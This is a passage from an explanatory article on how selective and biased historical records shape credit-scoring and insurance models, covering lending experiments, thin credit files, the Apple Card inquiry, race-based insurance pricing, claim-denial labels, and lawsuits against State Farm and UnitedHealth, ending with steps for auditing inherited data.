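Most methods barely improved on ignoring the refused applicants. The researchers' own method, in the last row, did best. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which favours methods that assume the lender used only recorded details. In the researchers' simulations, the Heckman model beat their method once staff overrode more than about 20% of the computer's decisions.

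The random loans were more useful for testing models than these small gains suggest. When the researchers tested a model only on approved loans, the AUC typically differed by 0.12 from its value on the random sample. They cut the error to 0.01 by adding refused applicants to the test and repeatedly drawing outcomes for them using probabilities from existing scores. They estimated that using this better test to decide how many people to approve could earn up to 5.7 cents more per dollar lent. The best training method added at most 2.1 cents.

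*Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at an Asian company whose loans averaged about $450. The company's staff had approved 44% of 311,200 applications over 33 months. For the experiment, the company approved every application for three weeks, which produced 5,999 loans. On these loans, a model trained only on previously approved loans had an AUC of 0.659.

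A version that also learned from the details of refused applicants, without their outcomes, reached an AUC of 0.706. The method assumes that what predicts default among approved borrowers also predicts it among refused applicants, once the model represents the two groups similarly, so the result doesn't contradict Hand and Henley. The three-week experiment suggests that this assumption was useful at this company. When the researchers added the true outcomes of a random 1% of the test loans, about 60 loans, the AUC rose to 0.721.

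*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment in Nigeria, with 46,937 new applicants to a phone-based lender that uses smartphone data to decide on applications. The lender approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its usual cut-off to the rest. First loans ranged from about $3 to $36, and interest was 15% to 22% a month.

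To find out whether the loans helped people, the researchers surveyed 1,618 of them about three months later. In this group, 7% of loans ended in default and 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. Those rates combine people above and below the cut-off, so they don't show how sound the lender's usual refusals were.

### What random lending costs

Kozodoi and colleagues base their profit estimates on an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33%, and, in one version, a loss of half the debt when a borrower defaults. On those figures, a lender loses about $80 on average on a loan with a 66% chance of default. Monedo would have lost about $158,000 in total on its 1,967 random loans, though its actual loan terms may have differed.

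A lender can limit the cost of testing its refusals by approving only a few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) report in *The Illusion of Improvement* that approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to reveal how far a model's own past refusals had distorted its training data, at almost no cost. They found that a lender judging by accuracy alone would choose not to run such a trial. Their results come from three datasets, and a lender with larger loans or riskier applicants could lose more.

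Borrowers can lose too, because the Nigerian lender bars anyone who defaults from applying again. On average, though, automatic approval improved people's reported well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly by reducing depression. Björkegren and colleagues found no large effect on income or spending. They followed people for only a few months, so they couldn't tell whether repeated borrowing at such high interest did harm later.

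All three lenders made small loans. Few banks would approve $200,000 mortgages at random, so evidence on mortgages has to come from approvals that varied for other reasons.

### Comparing strict and lenient decisions

One source of variation is the difference between loan officers. Suppose a bank assigns applications to two officers at random, 100 each:

| Officer | Approved | Defaults | Default rate |
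|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Lenient | 60 | 5 | 8.3% |

Because applicants were assigned to officers at random, the two groups should be similar. The lenient officer approved 20 more applicants and had 3 more defaults, so people whom only the strict officer would refuse default at a rate of about 15%, which can't be worked out from either officer's default rate alone.

The calculation assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. If the two look for different things, the 20 extra loans don't correspond to any particular group of people. The comparison also gives no information about the 40 applicants in every 100 whom both would refuse. The Asian lender that Hu and colleagues studied assigned applications to its staff at random before the experiment, so its records suit this method.

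*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) applied the same logic to banks. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, US regulators periodically examine whether banks meet the credit needs of their local communities. Banks approve more mortgages shortly before an exam. The exam dates have little to do with any applicant's finances, so the extra loans can be used to measure repayment among people who would usually just miss approval. The data included 2,324 banks with at least one exam.

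This is weaker evidence than random approval would give. Banks increase lending most in the neighbourhoods that count towards the exam, so the extra borrowers may differ from people who narrowly miss approval elsewhere. The method also covers only applicants near the cut-off, so the researchers needed a statistical model of lending to estimate the risk of everyone else.

### Why thin files make scores noisy

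Blattner and Nelson studied why credit scores predict default less accurately for some groups. A thin file, which is a credit file with few accounts or a short history, can lead a lender to refuse a loan even when the score is right on average.

Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each contain 50 people with a 4% risk of default and 50 with a 16% risk. A bank approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 8%. In the group with long credit histories, the bank's model can distinguish the two kinds of applicants, so the bank approves the 50 with the lower risk. In the group with little credit history, the model can't distinguish them, so it gives everyone the group's correct average risk of 10%. The bank rejects all 100, including the 50 whose risk is 4%.

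This is noise, meaning random error in the individual estimates. Bias would make the estimates for a whole group too high or too low. Noise doesn't always lead to refusals. If the bank's limit were 12%, it would approve everyone with a thin file, including the 50 risky borrowers.

Blattner and Nelson used TransUnion credit files on 50 million people and studied those who applied for mortgages. Credit files don't list race, which most lenders aren't allowed to collect, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. To judge applicants who didn't get a mortgage, they checked whether these people fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years.

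The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7% lower for applicants from racial and ethnic minorities than for others. It was 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for everyone else.

The researchers then tested whether better modelling would narrow the accuracy gap. They built their own models, some with 219 variables, and trained a separate model for each group in case default had different causes in each. They also gave the groups equal weight in case the larger one had dominated training. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

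The contents of the files mattered more. The credit score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also more likely to have a past default, which made their later repayment harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that these kinds of differences accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap.

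Much of the remaining gap concerned people who had never defaulted. This may be because their incomes are less stable, which a credit file can't show, or because they borrow from lenders that don't report to the main bureaus. Payday lenders, who make small loans at high interest, often don't report repaid loans, but unpaid ones frequently end up in the files. When the researchers added payday-loan records from another bureau to their models, the gap stayed the same.

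Blattner and Nelson use a model of the mortgage market to estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that risk and noise both follow bell curves. It also holds the groups' actual default risks fixed, so it measures only how much the noise adds to the gap.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about better models. Their machine-learning model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers than a widely used credit score. They attribute this to its better handling of poor-quality data. The two studies are compatible if a new model makes scores more accurate for everyone but leaves much of the accuracy gap between groups, since it still can't distinguish two people whose thin files are identical.

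Past refusals can also keep credit files thin. If a bank turns away a safe borrower for lack of credit history, the borrower doesn't get the loan that would have created one. Blattner told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the data was "flawed for all sorts of historical reasons".

### How many Americans have no credit file?

In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that 25.9 million adults, or 11% of the total, had no credit record in 2010. People widely cited the figure, but it was nearly twice as high as it should have been. In June 2025 the bureau published a correction, *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025):

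| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| A record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| A credit score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The bureau had subtracted the number of adults with credit records from the number of adults in the census. It took the number with records from a large sample of files that left out anyone whose record contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection, or closed accounts, so the bureau counted these people as having no record.

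A smaller mistake had made the estimate too low. The bureau had counted people as having a record when their file contained only inquiries, the entries that appear when a lender checks someone's credit. Correcting this alone would have raised the estimate from 11% to 12%. Correcting it and using a more complete sample lowered the estimate to 5.8%, or 13.5 million people. By 2020 the number had fallen to 7.0 million.

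The correction had less effect on the share of adults without a standard score in 2010, which fell only from 19.3% to about 18.4%. Most people who left the table's first row moved to the second, because a file with only closed accounts or old debts rarely contains enough for a score. But the two groups may need different help, because people with no record don't have a file. Someone with an unpaid medical bill in collection has one that a lender can find and that could lead a model to a wrong prediction.

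### Accounts in a husband's name

Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, American lenders openly judged women by their sex and marital status. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), they generally refused to give women credit in their own right, even women with full-time jobs. Women typically needed a man to co-sign. Credit managers assumed, for example, that a woman would earn less once she had children.

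If a wife paid the bills on an account in her husband's name, the repayment history went on his record. After a divorce or his death, she could look like someone who had never borrowed.

The Act banned lenders from using sex or marital status in credit decisions. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, also covers credit reporting. When a lender opens an account that both spouses may use or must repay, it must mark the account as shared. If it reports the account to a credit bureau, it must do so in a way that lets the bureau list the account under each spouse's name. If an existing shared account isn't marked, either spouse can request the marking in writing, and the lender must add it within 90 days.

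Spouses can still have different files under the rule. A mortgage or card that only one spouse signed for, and that the other can't use, appears only in the signer's file. A wife who doesn't know that an old account is missing from her file has no reason to ask for a change.

Couples often share a card by making one of them an authorised user, who may spend on the account but is generally not liable for the debt. The lender doesn't check this person's credit history first. The New York report says that an authorised user can start to build a history this way, but that lenders may give it less weight than a history built on the user's own account. If the main holder misses payments, the authorised user's record can also suffer. Depending on the state, a spouse who is an authorised user may be liable for the debt, even though lenders may give less weight to their history of repaying it.

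### The Apple Card inquiry

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got one and on what terms. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property together. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, Goldman Sachs raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

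The New York department reviewed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 people from the state who applied between the launch and the first complaints. It used regression analysis to compare outcomes for men and women while holding other recorded factors constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no violation of fair-lending law and no policy of setting lower limits for women. The bank could explain its decision in every complaint the department received.

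Many of the couples who complained believed that shared finances entitled them to equal terms. The department found that spouses usually had different credit scores and histories. In some couples only one spouse was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. The Apple Card made such differences more visible because it did not allow authorised users, so each spouse who wanted one had to apply separately.

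The finding is strong evidence that the bank did not apply different standards to men and women with similar files, but it can't show that the files represented men and women equally well. Suppose a man and a woman have always paid a mortgage and four credit cards together, but only one card is in her name and everything else is in his. A regression would compare her with men who have one card and no mortgage. If those men also got low limits, she would appear to have been treated fairly, even though her file left out most of what she had helped to repay.

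A better check would be to compare later repayment, as Obermeyer and colleagues compared illness among patients with the same risk score. If women repaid more reliably than men with equivalent files and similar limits, the files would be understating their creditworthiness. The New York data covered only about the first three months of the card, too short a period for this comparison.

The department cautioned that its finding did not disprove unequal access to credit. Most of the people who complained could already borrow easily elsewhere, so they were not typical of people excluded because of thin files. It also warned of "legacy bias", which lenders can carry into new models by developing and testing them on past lending data. For example, people with subprime loans, which have worse terms, are more likely to default than similar people with ordinary loans. In 2012 Wells Fargo settled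 a federal case after investigators found that it had steered Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages while offering better loans to similar white borrowers. A model trained on those repayment records could treat the effects of the bank's terms as evidence about the borrowers.

To try to fill some of the gaps, Goldman Sachs also invited some applicants with little or no credit history to share their record of buying Apple devices. It offered those it approved a credit limit of up to $2,500. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the purchase data did not make its decisions more accurate.

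## Insurance: what old tables, territories and claim decisions pass on

Insurers buy credit files too, and combine them with their own records, which can be much older. Outsiders know very little about which of these records insurers use to train models. The evidence comes mostly from archives, regulators, actuaries and lawsuits. It covers old records, prices and claim decisions, so claims about what a model learned from them are usually inferences.

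### How a mortality table works

A mortality table lists the chance of dying within a year at each age. Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, build one by counting deaths. If an insurer covered 50,000 people aged 60 for a year and 500 of them died, the death rate at 60 is 1%. Actuaries then smooth out random variation between ages and often add a safety margin.

If the death rate at 60 is 1%, a one-year policy that pays $10,000 on death must bring in $100 from each 60-year-old to cover expected claims. If the rate at 61 is 1.1%, a two-year policy must bring in $100 per original customer for the first year and $108.90 for the second, because only 99% of customers live to start the second year. Insurers reduce these sums for the interest they earn and add their expenses and profit.

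A mortality table is a simple predictive model. Its labels are selective because it covers only people the insurer accepted, often after a medical examination. It also separates those people only by the categories the insurer chose to record.

### Race-based premiums

One of those categories was race. Industrial life insurers sold small policies to working families, usually enough to pay for a funeral, and their agents collected the premiums weekly at the door. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) traces how insurers priced these policies. In 1881 Prudential cut the benefits of Black policyholders by a third but kept their premiums the same, and other companies followed. Massachusetts banned the practice in 1884, and some other northern states passed similar laws, but in response Prudential stopped seeking Black customers in those states.

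The death rates behind the prices were real. American life expectancy at birth in 1900 was about 47.6 years for white people and 33.0 for Black people. Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at Prudential, attributed the higher Black death rate to inherited weakness in an 1896 book. W. E. B. Du Bois and Kelly Miller attributed it to living conditions in their replies. The gap in life expectancy had shrunk to about four years by 2019, which fits their explanation much better than Hoffman's.

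Most insurers had stopped selling race-based policies by the early 1970s, but some kept collecting the higher premiums on existing policies. American General agreed to a $206 million settlement in 2000 after regulators investigated. MetLife agreed in 2002 to pay up to $160 million over policies it had sold between 1901 and 1972. Heen counts 16 major settlements by 2004, worth over $556 million and covering about 14.8 million policies.

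Archives and settlements document the race-based pricing, but no public evidence shows that an insurer has trained a model on these policies. If one did, deleting the race column would not stop the model from distinguishing Black and white customers by age, premium and benefit. Suppose ten cents a week bought a white customer $150 of cover and a Black customer of the same age $100. The model could learn that people who got less cover for their money died younger, and treat an old discriminatory price as a sign of poor health.

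### Policies with no smoker field

By contrast, insurers left smoking out. One American company began offering non-smokers a discount in 1964, but separate prices for smokers and non-smokers became common only around the early 1980s. Many older policies have no smoker field, and the insurer can't recover this information from the original application if it didn't include a question about smoking.

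Actuaries handle the gap with a combined table. If s is the share of smokers, the combined death rate is

q = s × q(smokers) + (1 − s) × q(non-smokers)

If the yearly death rate at age 50 is 1.0% for smokers and 0.4% for non-smokers, a group with 40% smokers has a combined rate of 0.64%. An actuary can use the combined rate to predict total claims as long as the assumed share of smokers is right, but that share changes. Non-smokers have a reason to drop an old policy and buy a cheaper new one. If half of them leave, smokers make up 57% of those who remain, and the combined rate rises to 0.74% although nobody's health has changed.

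The model's mistake would depend on how its developers treated the blank. If a data migration had filled it with 0 for "non-smoker", then 10,000 old policies at 0.64% and 10,000 genuine non-smokers at 0.4% would average 0.52%, and the model would overstate the genuine non-smokers' risk by 30%.

Keeping "unknown" as a separate value avoids that error but creates another. In the old files, "unknown" means the customer bought the policy before the insurer asked about smoking. A new applicant who skips the question would be assigned the death rate of customers from the 1970s. An actuary who knows the company's history would see the difference immediately, but a developer with only the data table might not.

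### Rating territories and credit-based insurance scores

Car and home insurers divide a state into rating territories, each with its own price factor. If claims cost $900 a year per car in one territory and $600 across the state, the territory's factor is 1.5. A presidential advisory panel reported in 1968 that insurers had also marked off city districts on maps, many of them Black neighbourhoods, and avoided or restricted business there.

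Small territories have few claims, so their averages are unreliable. Actuaries commonly blend the recent figure with a fallback:

new factor = Z × recent factor + (1 − Z) × fallback

Z measures how far actuaries trust the recent data. A classic rule sets it to √(n / 1,082), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of claims. The remaining weight, 1 − Z, goes to a fallback, which is often the factor already in use, so an old price can persist. For example, a territory might have a factor of 1.4 although its claims are now no higher than the state average. With 270 claims at each review, Z is about 0.5. The factor falls to 1.2 at the first review, 1.1 at the second and 1.05 at the third, so residents still pay extra after three reviews.

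A credit-based insurance score uses much the same credit file as an ordinary credit score, but it is built to predict insurance claims instead of missed payments. Insurers began using such scores widely in the 1990s. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't allow them for car insurance. Where insurers use them, changes in credit reporting can also affect premiums. A driver whose missed student-loan payments reappeared on their credit report in 2025 could have been scored as a higher insurance risk without driving any differently.

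### Do prices carry old segregation?

The Federal Trade Commission ran the most detailed test of insurance scores. For *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), it matched car policies from five insurers with race and ethnicity data, mainly from the Social Security Administration. The scores predicted claims. Using them raised average predicted risk by 10% for Black customers and 4.2% for Hispanic customers, and lowered it slightly for white customers.

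The Commission then tested whether the score worked only by standing in for race. It refitted the model with race, ethnicity and income included, so that the score had to predict differences between people in the same group. The increases shrank only to 8.9% and 3.5%, so most of the effect did not come from the score standing in for race. One commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented, partly because the insurers had supplied the data voluntarily.

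The Texas Department of Insurance reached a similar result in 2004 and 2005 using data on about 2 million policies. Black policyholders' scores averaged 10% to 35% worse than white policyholders', but the scores still predicted losses after the department accounted for other rating factors.

Tests of location are less favourable to insurers. In 2017 ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared car insurance quotes for the same safe driver in different ZIP codes with the average amount insurers had paid out in each. Of 34 Illinois companies, 33 charged at least 10% more on average in mostly minority areas than in white areas with similar payouts, and six of them charged over 30% more. Insurers objected that the payouts were averages across companies, while each company sets prices based on its own customers. That could explain some of the differences, but it doesn't easily explain why nearly every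 company's prices differed in the same direction.

*Redlining or Risk?* (Ong and Stoll, 2007) found that premiums in Los Angeles varied with both measured risk and the racial and economic make-up of a neighbourhood. Both studies found a racial difference in price, but neither traced today's territories back to the maps of the 1930s or 1960s, so the link to older housing policy remains a plausible inference.

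### "The factor predicts losses"

Insurers reply that their factors predict claims, and that ignoring a good predictor makes safer customers subsidise riskier ones. American law broadly accepts this argument, and usually treats a price difference as fair if expected losses justify it. The argument is also a good answer to the charge that insurers picked a factor out of prejudice.

Testing a pattern against claims doesn't settle where it came from. Hoffman's employer had accurate death rates but was wrong about their cause. Suppose a city built a motorway through a Black neighbourhood in the 1960s, and the traffic still causes accidents there. A high territory factor would forecast claims correctly, and it would also charge today's residents for the planners' decision. No test against claims could distinguish between these descriptions, because both predict the same claims.

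As with the bank's guarantor rule, a correct forecast is enough for some decisions, such as setting next year's price. But a legislature deciding who should bear the cost of the motorway also needs to know why the rate is high, as does a company using the factor to judge drivers who have moved elsewhere.

The reply also assumes that recorded claims measure losses. Two drivers might each have a $900 dent and a $500 deductible. One has savings and pays for the whole repair herself, because a claim could raise her premium. The other can't afford that and claims the remaining $400. The damage was the same, but only the second driver has a claim on file. If people with low credit scores are less often able to pay for repairs themselves, the score partly predicts who files. That still helps an insurer forecast its costs, but it is weak evidence that someone drives worse.

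### "Referred" and "denied" are decisions

After a customer files a claim, the insurer's staff or software fill in the next fields. "Referred for investigation" means that a person or program flagged the claim for a closer look, and "denied" means that the insurer declined to pay. Neither label establishes fraud or a lack of medical need.

*Analysis of a Commercial Insurance Policy to Deny Coverage* cites a congressional investigation of Anthem, a large health insurer that refused to pay for some emergency visits when the final diagnosis was minor. Anthem reviewed 10% to 20% of emergency visits for denial but denied only 4% to 7%. A model trained with "reviewed" as its label would therefore learn mostly about visits that Anthem paid for.

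Denials are often temporary as well. *Variation in medical claim denials* compares types of insurance, including Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide the benefits of Medicare, the public programme for older Americans:

| Service and insurer | Denied at first | Denials overturned | Denied in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, Medicare Advantage | 10.5% | 60.8% | 4.1% |
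| Professional services, commercial | 7.8% | 46.4% | 4.2% |
| Inpatient care, Medicare Advantage | 20.0% | 58.5% | 8.3% |
| Inpatient care, commercial | 14.9% | 72.8% | 4.1% |

For professional services, Medicare Advantage plans initially deny a larger share of claims than commercial insurers do, but the final denial rates are about the same. A developer who stored only the first decision would train a model on many claims marked as denied that the insurer later agreed to pay.

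Coverage rules can also change what a denial means. According to *Claim Denials for Cancer-Related Next-Generation Sequencing in Medicare*, Medicare denied 16.8% of claims for a type of genetic cancer test before a national coverage rule took effect in 2018, 20.3% after it, and 27.4% after an amendment in 2020. The reasons for many denials are missing, and use of the tests grew a lot, so the rule may not explain the whole rise. But the rise probably doesn't mean that patients' need for the test had fallen.

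"Denied" can still be the right label when a model is meant to predict what an insurer will do. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model that predicts which bills an insurer will reject, so that doctors' offices can fix their paperwork. The researchers trained and tested it on 678,881 billing lines sent to one American insurer, which had denied 31.9% of them, and it reached an AUC of 0.865 on later claims. If the insurer used the same model to decide what to pay, it would repeat its old decisions.

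Fraud labels also depend on which claims insurers investigate. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claims each contain 50 fraudulent ones. If an insurer investigates a random 10% of the first group and a random 30% of the second, and catches every fraud it investigates, it will find about 5 in the first group and 15 in the second. A model that counts every other claim as honest will learn that the second group is three times as fraudulent, and will flag more of its claims for investigation.

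Dividing by the number of investigations gives the correct rate, 5% in both groups. That works here because the insurer chose claims to investigate at random. Real investigators pick claims that look suspicious, so the claims they check don't represent the ones they don't check.

### Huskey v. State Farm

A lawsuit against State Farm, the largest American home insurer, is about this kind of sorting. Jacqueline Huskey sued in December 2022, and Riian Wynn later joined her. Both are Black homeowners in Illinois. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that State Farm uses algorithms to separate simple claims from those that might be complex or fraudulent, and that these tools send Black customers' claims for extra scrutiny more often.

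The plaintiffs' main evidence is a 2021 YouGov survey of State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states:

| Respondents' experience | 648 white policyholders | 151 Black policyholders |
|---|---|---|
| Payment within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Had to supply extra paperwork | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

The paperwork gap is so large that it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. The other two gaps are less certain, with the plaintiffs putting the chance of a random result at less than 5% for the payment gap and less than 10% for the gap in contacts. All three gaps also compare raw percentages, so if Black respondents tended to have more complicated damage or older homes, that could explain some of the difference.

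Wynn's own story comes closer to a controlled comparison. A storm tore the roof covering off her townhouse and the ones attached to it. She and a white neighbour, also insured by State Farm, filed claims for similar damage on the same day, and she says hers took about three months longer. But the comparison covers only two claims, and it can't show whether software or a person caused the delay.

The link to old data is weaker still. The plaintiffs allege that the tools use biased historical data, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove. They support the allegation with examples from elsewhere, including the health score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. They also cite a 2022 State Farm patent on pricing, in which the company recognised that biased training data can produce a biased model. The patent doesn't show what data State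 Farm used to handle claims.

State Farm denies discriminating and told Courthouse News that it was dedicated to "paying what we owe, promptly and courteously". In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed parts of the case but let one claim under the Fair Housing Act continue. She held that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between the policy and the racial gaps, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations could support a case, assuming they are true.

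The case has moved slowly. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* reproduces a February 2024 order in which a magistrate judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first and left data on the whole group's claims for later. In January 2025 the court denied the plaintiffs' request to force further disclosure. In February 2026 the Clearinghouse listed discovery, when each side must share evidence, as ongoing. No court has yet found that the tools treat Black customers differently, or that old data is the reason.

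### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, describes the dispute in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

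The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth let the nH Predict program replace doctors' judgment. The company disputes this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (UnitedHealth Group, 2026), where it calls the program a "care support tool". It says that care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve cover but not deny it, and that a physician reviews every case that could end in denial. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 physicians who do these reviews.

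Both accounts could be partly true, since a prediction can influence which cases reach a physician. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's projected days. Staff who missed it risked discipline. Such a target would also make simple checks of the program unreliable, because a forecast that employees work to match will look accurate whether or not patients were ready to leave.

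The 90% error rate that many reports give for nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the figure doesn't measure how often nH Predict is wrong overall. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials unreviewed. If all 20 appeals were decided correctly, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for the unreviewed denials. But very ill people may be less able to appeal, which could make it too low.

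### What nH Predict could have learned from past stays

A recorded length of stay shows when a patient left the hospital, and patients leave for reasons other than recovery. Suppose half of all patients with a certain fracture need 16 days of care and half need 24. If their insurer stops paying after 20 days and the second group goes home then, the recorded average is 18 days, although the average need is 20.

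A model trained on those records would predict 18 days. If the insurer then stopped paying at 18, the next set of records would average 17. Retrained on each new set, the model would predict 17 days, then 16.5, and so on towards 16. Each version would fit its own data, but half the patients would lose more of the care they needed each time.

It is not known whether anything like this happened with nH Predict. It would depend on where the six million records came from, who paid for those stays, and whether the developers separated patients who recovered from patients whose cover ran out.

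In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins cites a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in July 2019. The increase is some evidence that the program affected denials, but because both arrived in the same month, we can't tell from the timing whether the program, the new reviewers or their instructions were responsible.

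UnitedHealth says that naviHealth also reviews stays in intensive rehabilitation units and long-term hospitals but doesn't use nH Predict there, so those stays could serve as a comparison group. If denials rose just as fast in those places, the program would be a less likely cause. Elkins refused the plaintiffs' request for documents on policies and practices at those facilities, on the grounds that nH Predict played no part in them. That makes sense for a dispute about the program's use, but it excludes some of the documents a researcher would want for that comparison.

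### What disclosure could change

The surviving claims against UnitedHealth are about contracts. Its policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. Elkins ordered it to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that Elkins granted requests at least partly in six of seven categories. But UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind the program, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim.

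The design documents may still show whether the developers trained the program on days paid for or on days until a patient could manage at home, which no outsider can determine now. To measure how large any error is, experts would need the records themselves, or a sample of patients with both a prediction and an independent outcome, such as whether they could walk or soon returned to hospital.

The plaintiffs may be able to win without any of this. One measure of damages proposed in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) is the amount customers overpaid for a plan that didn't include the promised review. Under that theory, the company could be liable even if a forecast was perfectly accurate. The plaintiffs have also asked for the pricing documents that UnitedHealth submits to Medicare, which could show how much rehabilitation it expected to pay for.

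A verdict is a long way off. On 1 September 2026, Elkins let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add the defence that courts shouldn't second-guess premiums filed with a regulator (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). She also moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest of the schedule. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class-action status and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial.

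The most useful evidence in the State Farm case would be the claims data that the court has left for later. Researchers could compare Black and white customers with similar damage and check whether the gap in delays appears only after software flags a claim. If the gap were just as wide among unflagged claims, the tools would be an unlikely explanation. To connect the flags to old records, researchers would also need to know which past cases the tools were trained on and who labelled those cases suspicious.

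More requests for such data are likely. Lawyers for policyholders now advise asking for AI training data in disputes over claims, according to Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*. Insurers themselves may not know whether their models are biased. Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* reports a survey by state regulators in which 92% of health insurers used or planned to use AI and nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias.

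Material disclosed to the other side also does not automatically become public. The State Farm court approved a confidentiality order in 2023, and the parties have filed some documents under seal. If either case settles, the public may never learn what the programs were trained on.

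## How to audit inherited data, step by step

The plaintiffs in the State Farm and UnitedHealth cases have to ask a court for records that the companies already hold. An institution checking its own model can start with the records it holds, its old manuals and the people who used them. The audit can follow eight steps, ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, but apparently nobody has tested the whole sequence on one model.

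### 1. Trace each field to its origin

For every field the model uses, including the label, the auditor writes down who entered it, when, from what source and for what purpose. The auditor then asks those people what they typed when they didn't know the answer. It also helps to ask what staff checked or demanded but didn't record, because the database will show no sign of it.

Interviews can reveal default values, fields that staff used for something other than what their names suggest, and entries that someone made after learning the outcome. Interviews fail when the right people have died or moved on, and those who remain may describe the official rule instead of what they did.

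The evidence for this step is mostly single cases. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues suspected a coding fault in an intensive-care database and confirmed it by writing to the team that maintained the data (*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, 2019).

A checklist can give the interviews structure. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) offers 11 questions, including whether the label is a fair proxy for patients' needs and whether some groups have more gaps in their data than others. The researchers tried it on four hospital readmission models and had concerns about the label in all four, because readmission measures how much care people use, which can differ from how much they need. The trial shows that the checklist can help auditors find real problems, but it doesn't show how many they would miss.

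### 2. Rebuild the codebook by date

An ordinary codebook gives each code one meaning. A dated one gives each meaning a start and an end, and it also lists rules that affected the data without appearing in it. For an invented bank it might begin like this:

| Field | Code or rule | Meaning | In force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 7 | Self-employed | 1981–1995 | Data-entry guide |
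| Employment | 7 | Retired | From 1996 | Memo to branches |
| Income | Blank | Loan of £5,000 or less, so the clerk didn't ask | 1988–2003 | Interview |
| None | Guarantor for under-25s | A second person promises to pay | From 1979 | Lending manual |

An analyst who had only the database could never write the last row.

The auditor then plots how often each code appears in each month. A jump in January 1996 would support the memo, while a gradual change over the following year would suggest that some branches were slow to read it. A jump that matches nothing on the list means either a document is missing or the customers really changed. Slow changes in habit are the hardest to find because no memo records them and they cause no jump in the plot.

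There is good evidence that this work helps. When the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data changed its software, grouping old and new codes under the same clinical concepts prevented most of the drop in models' accuracy at predicting deaths.

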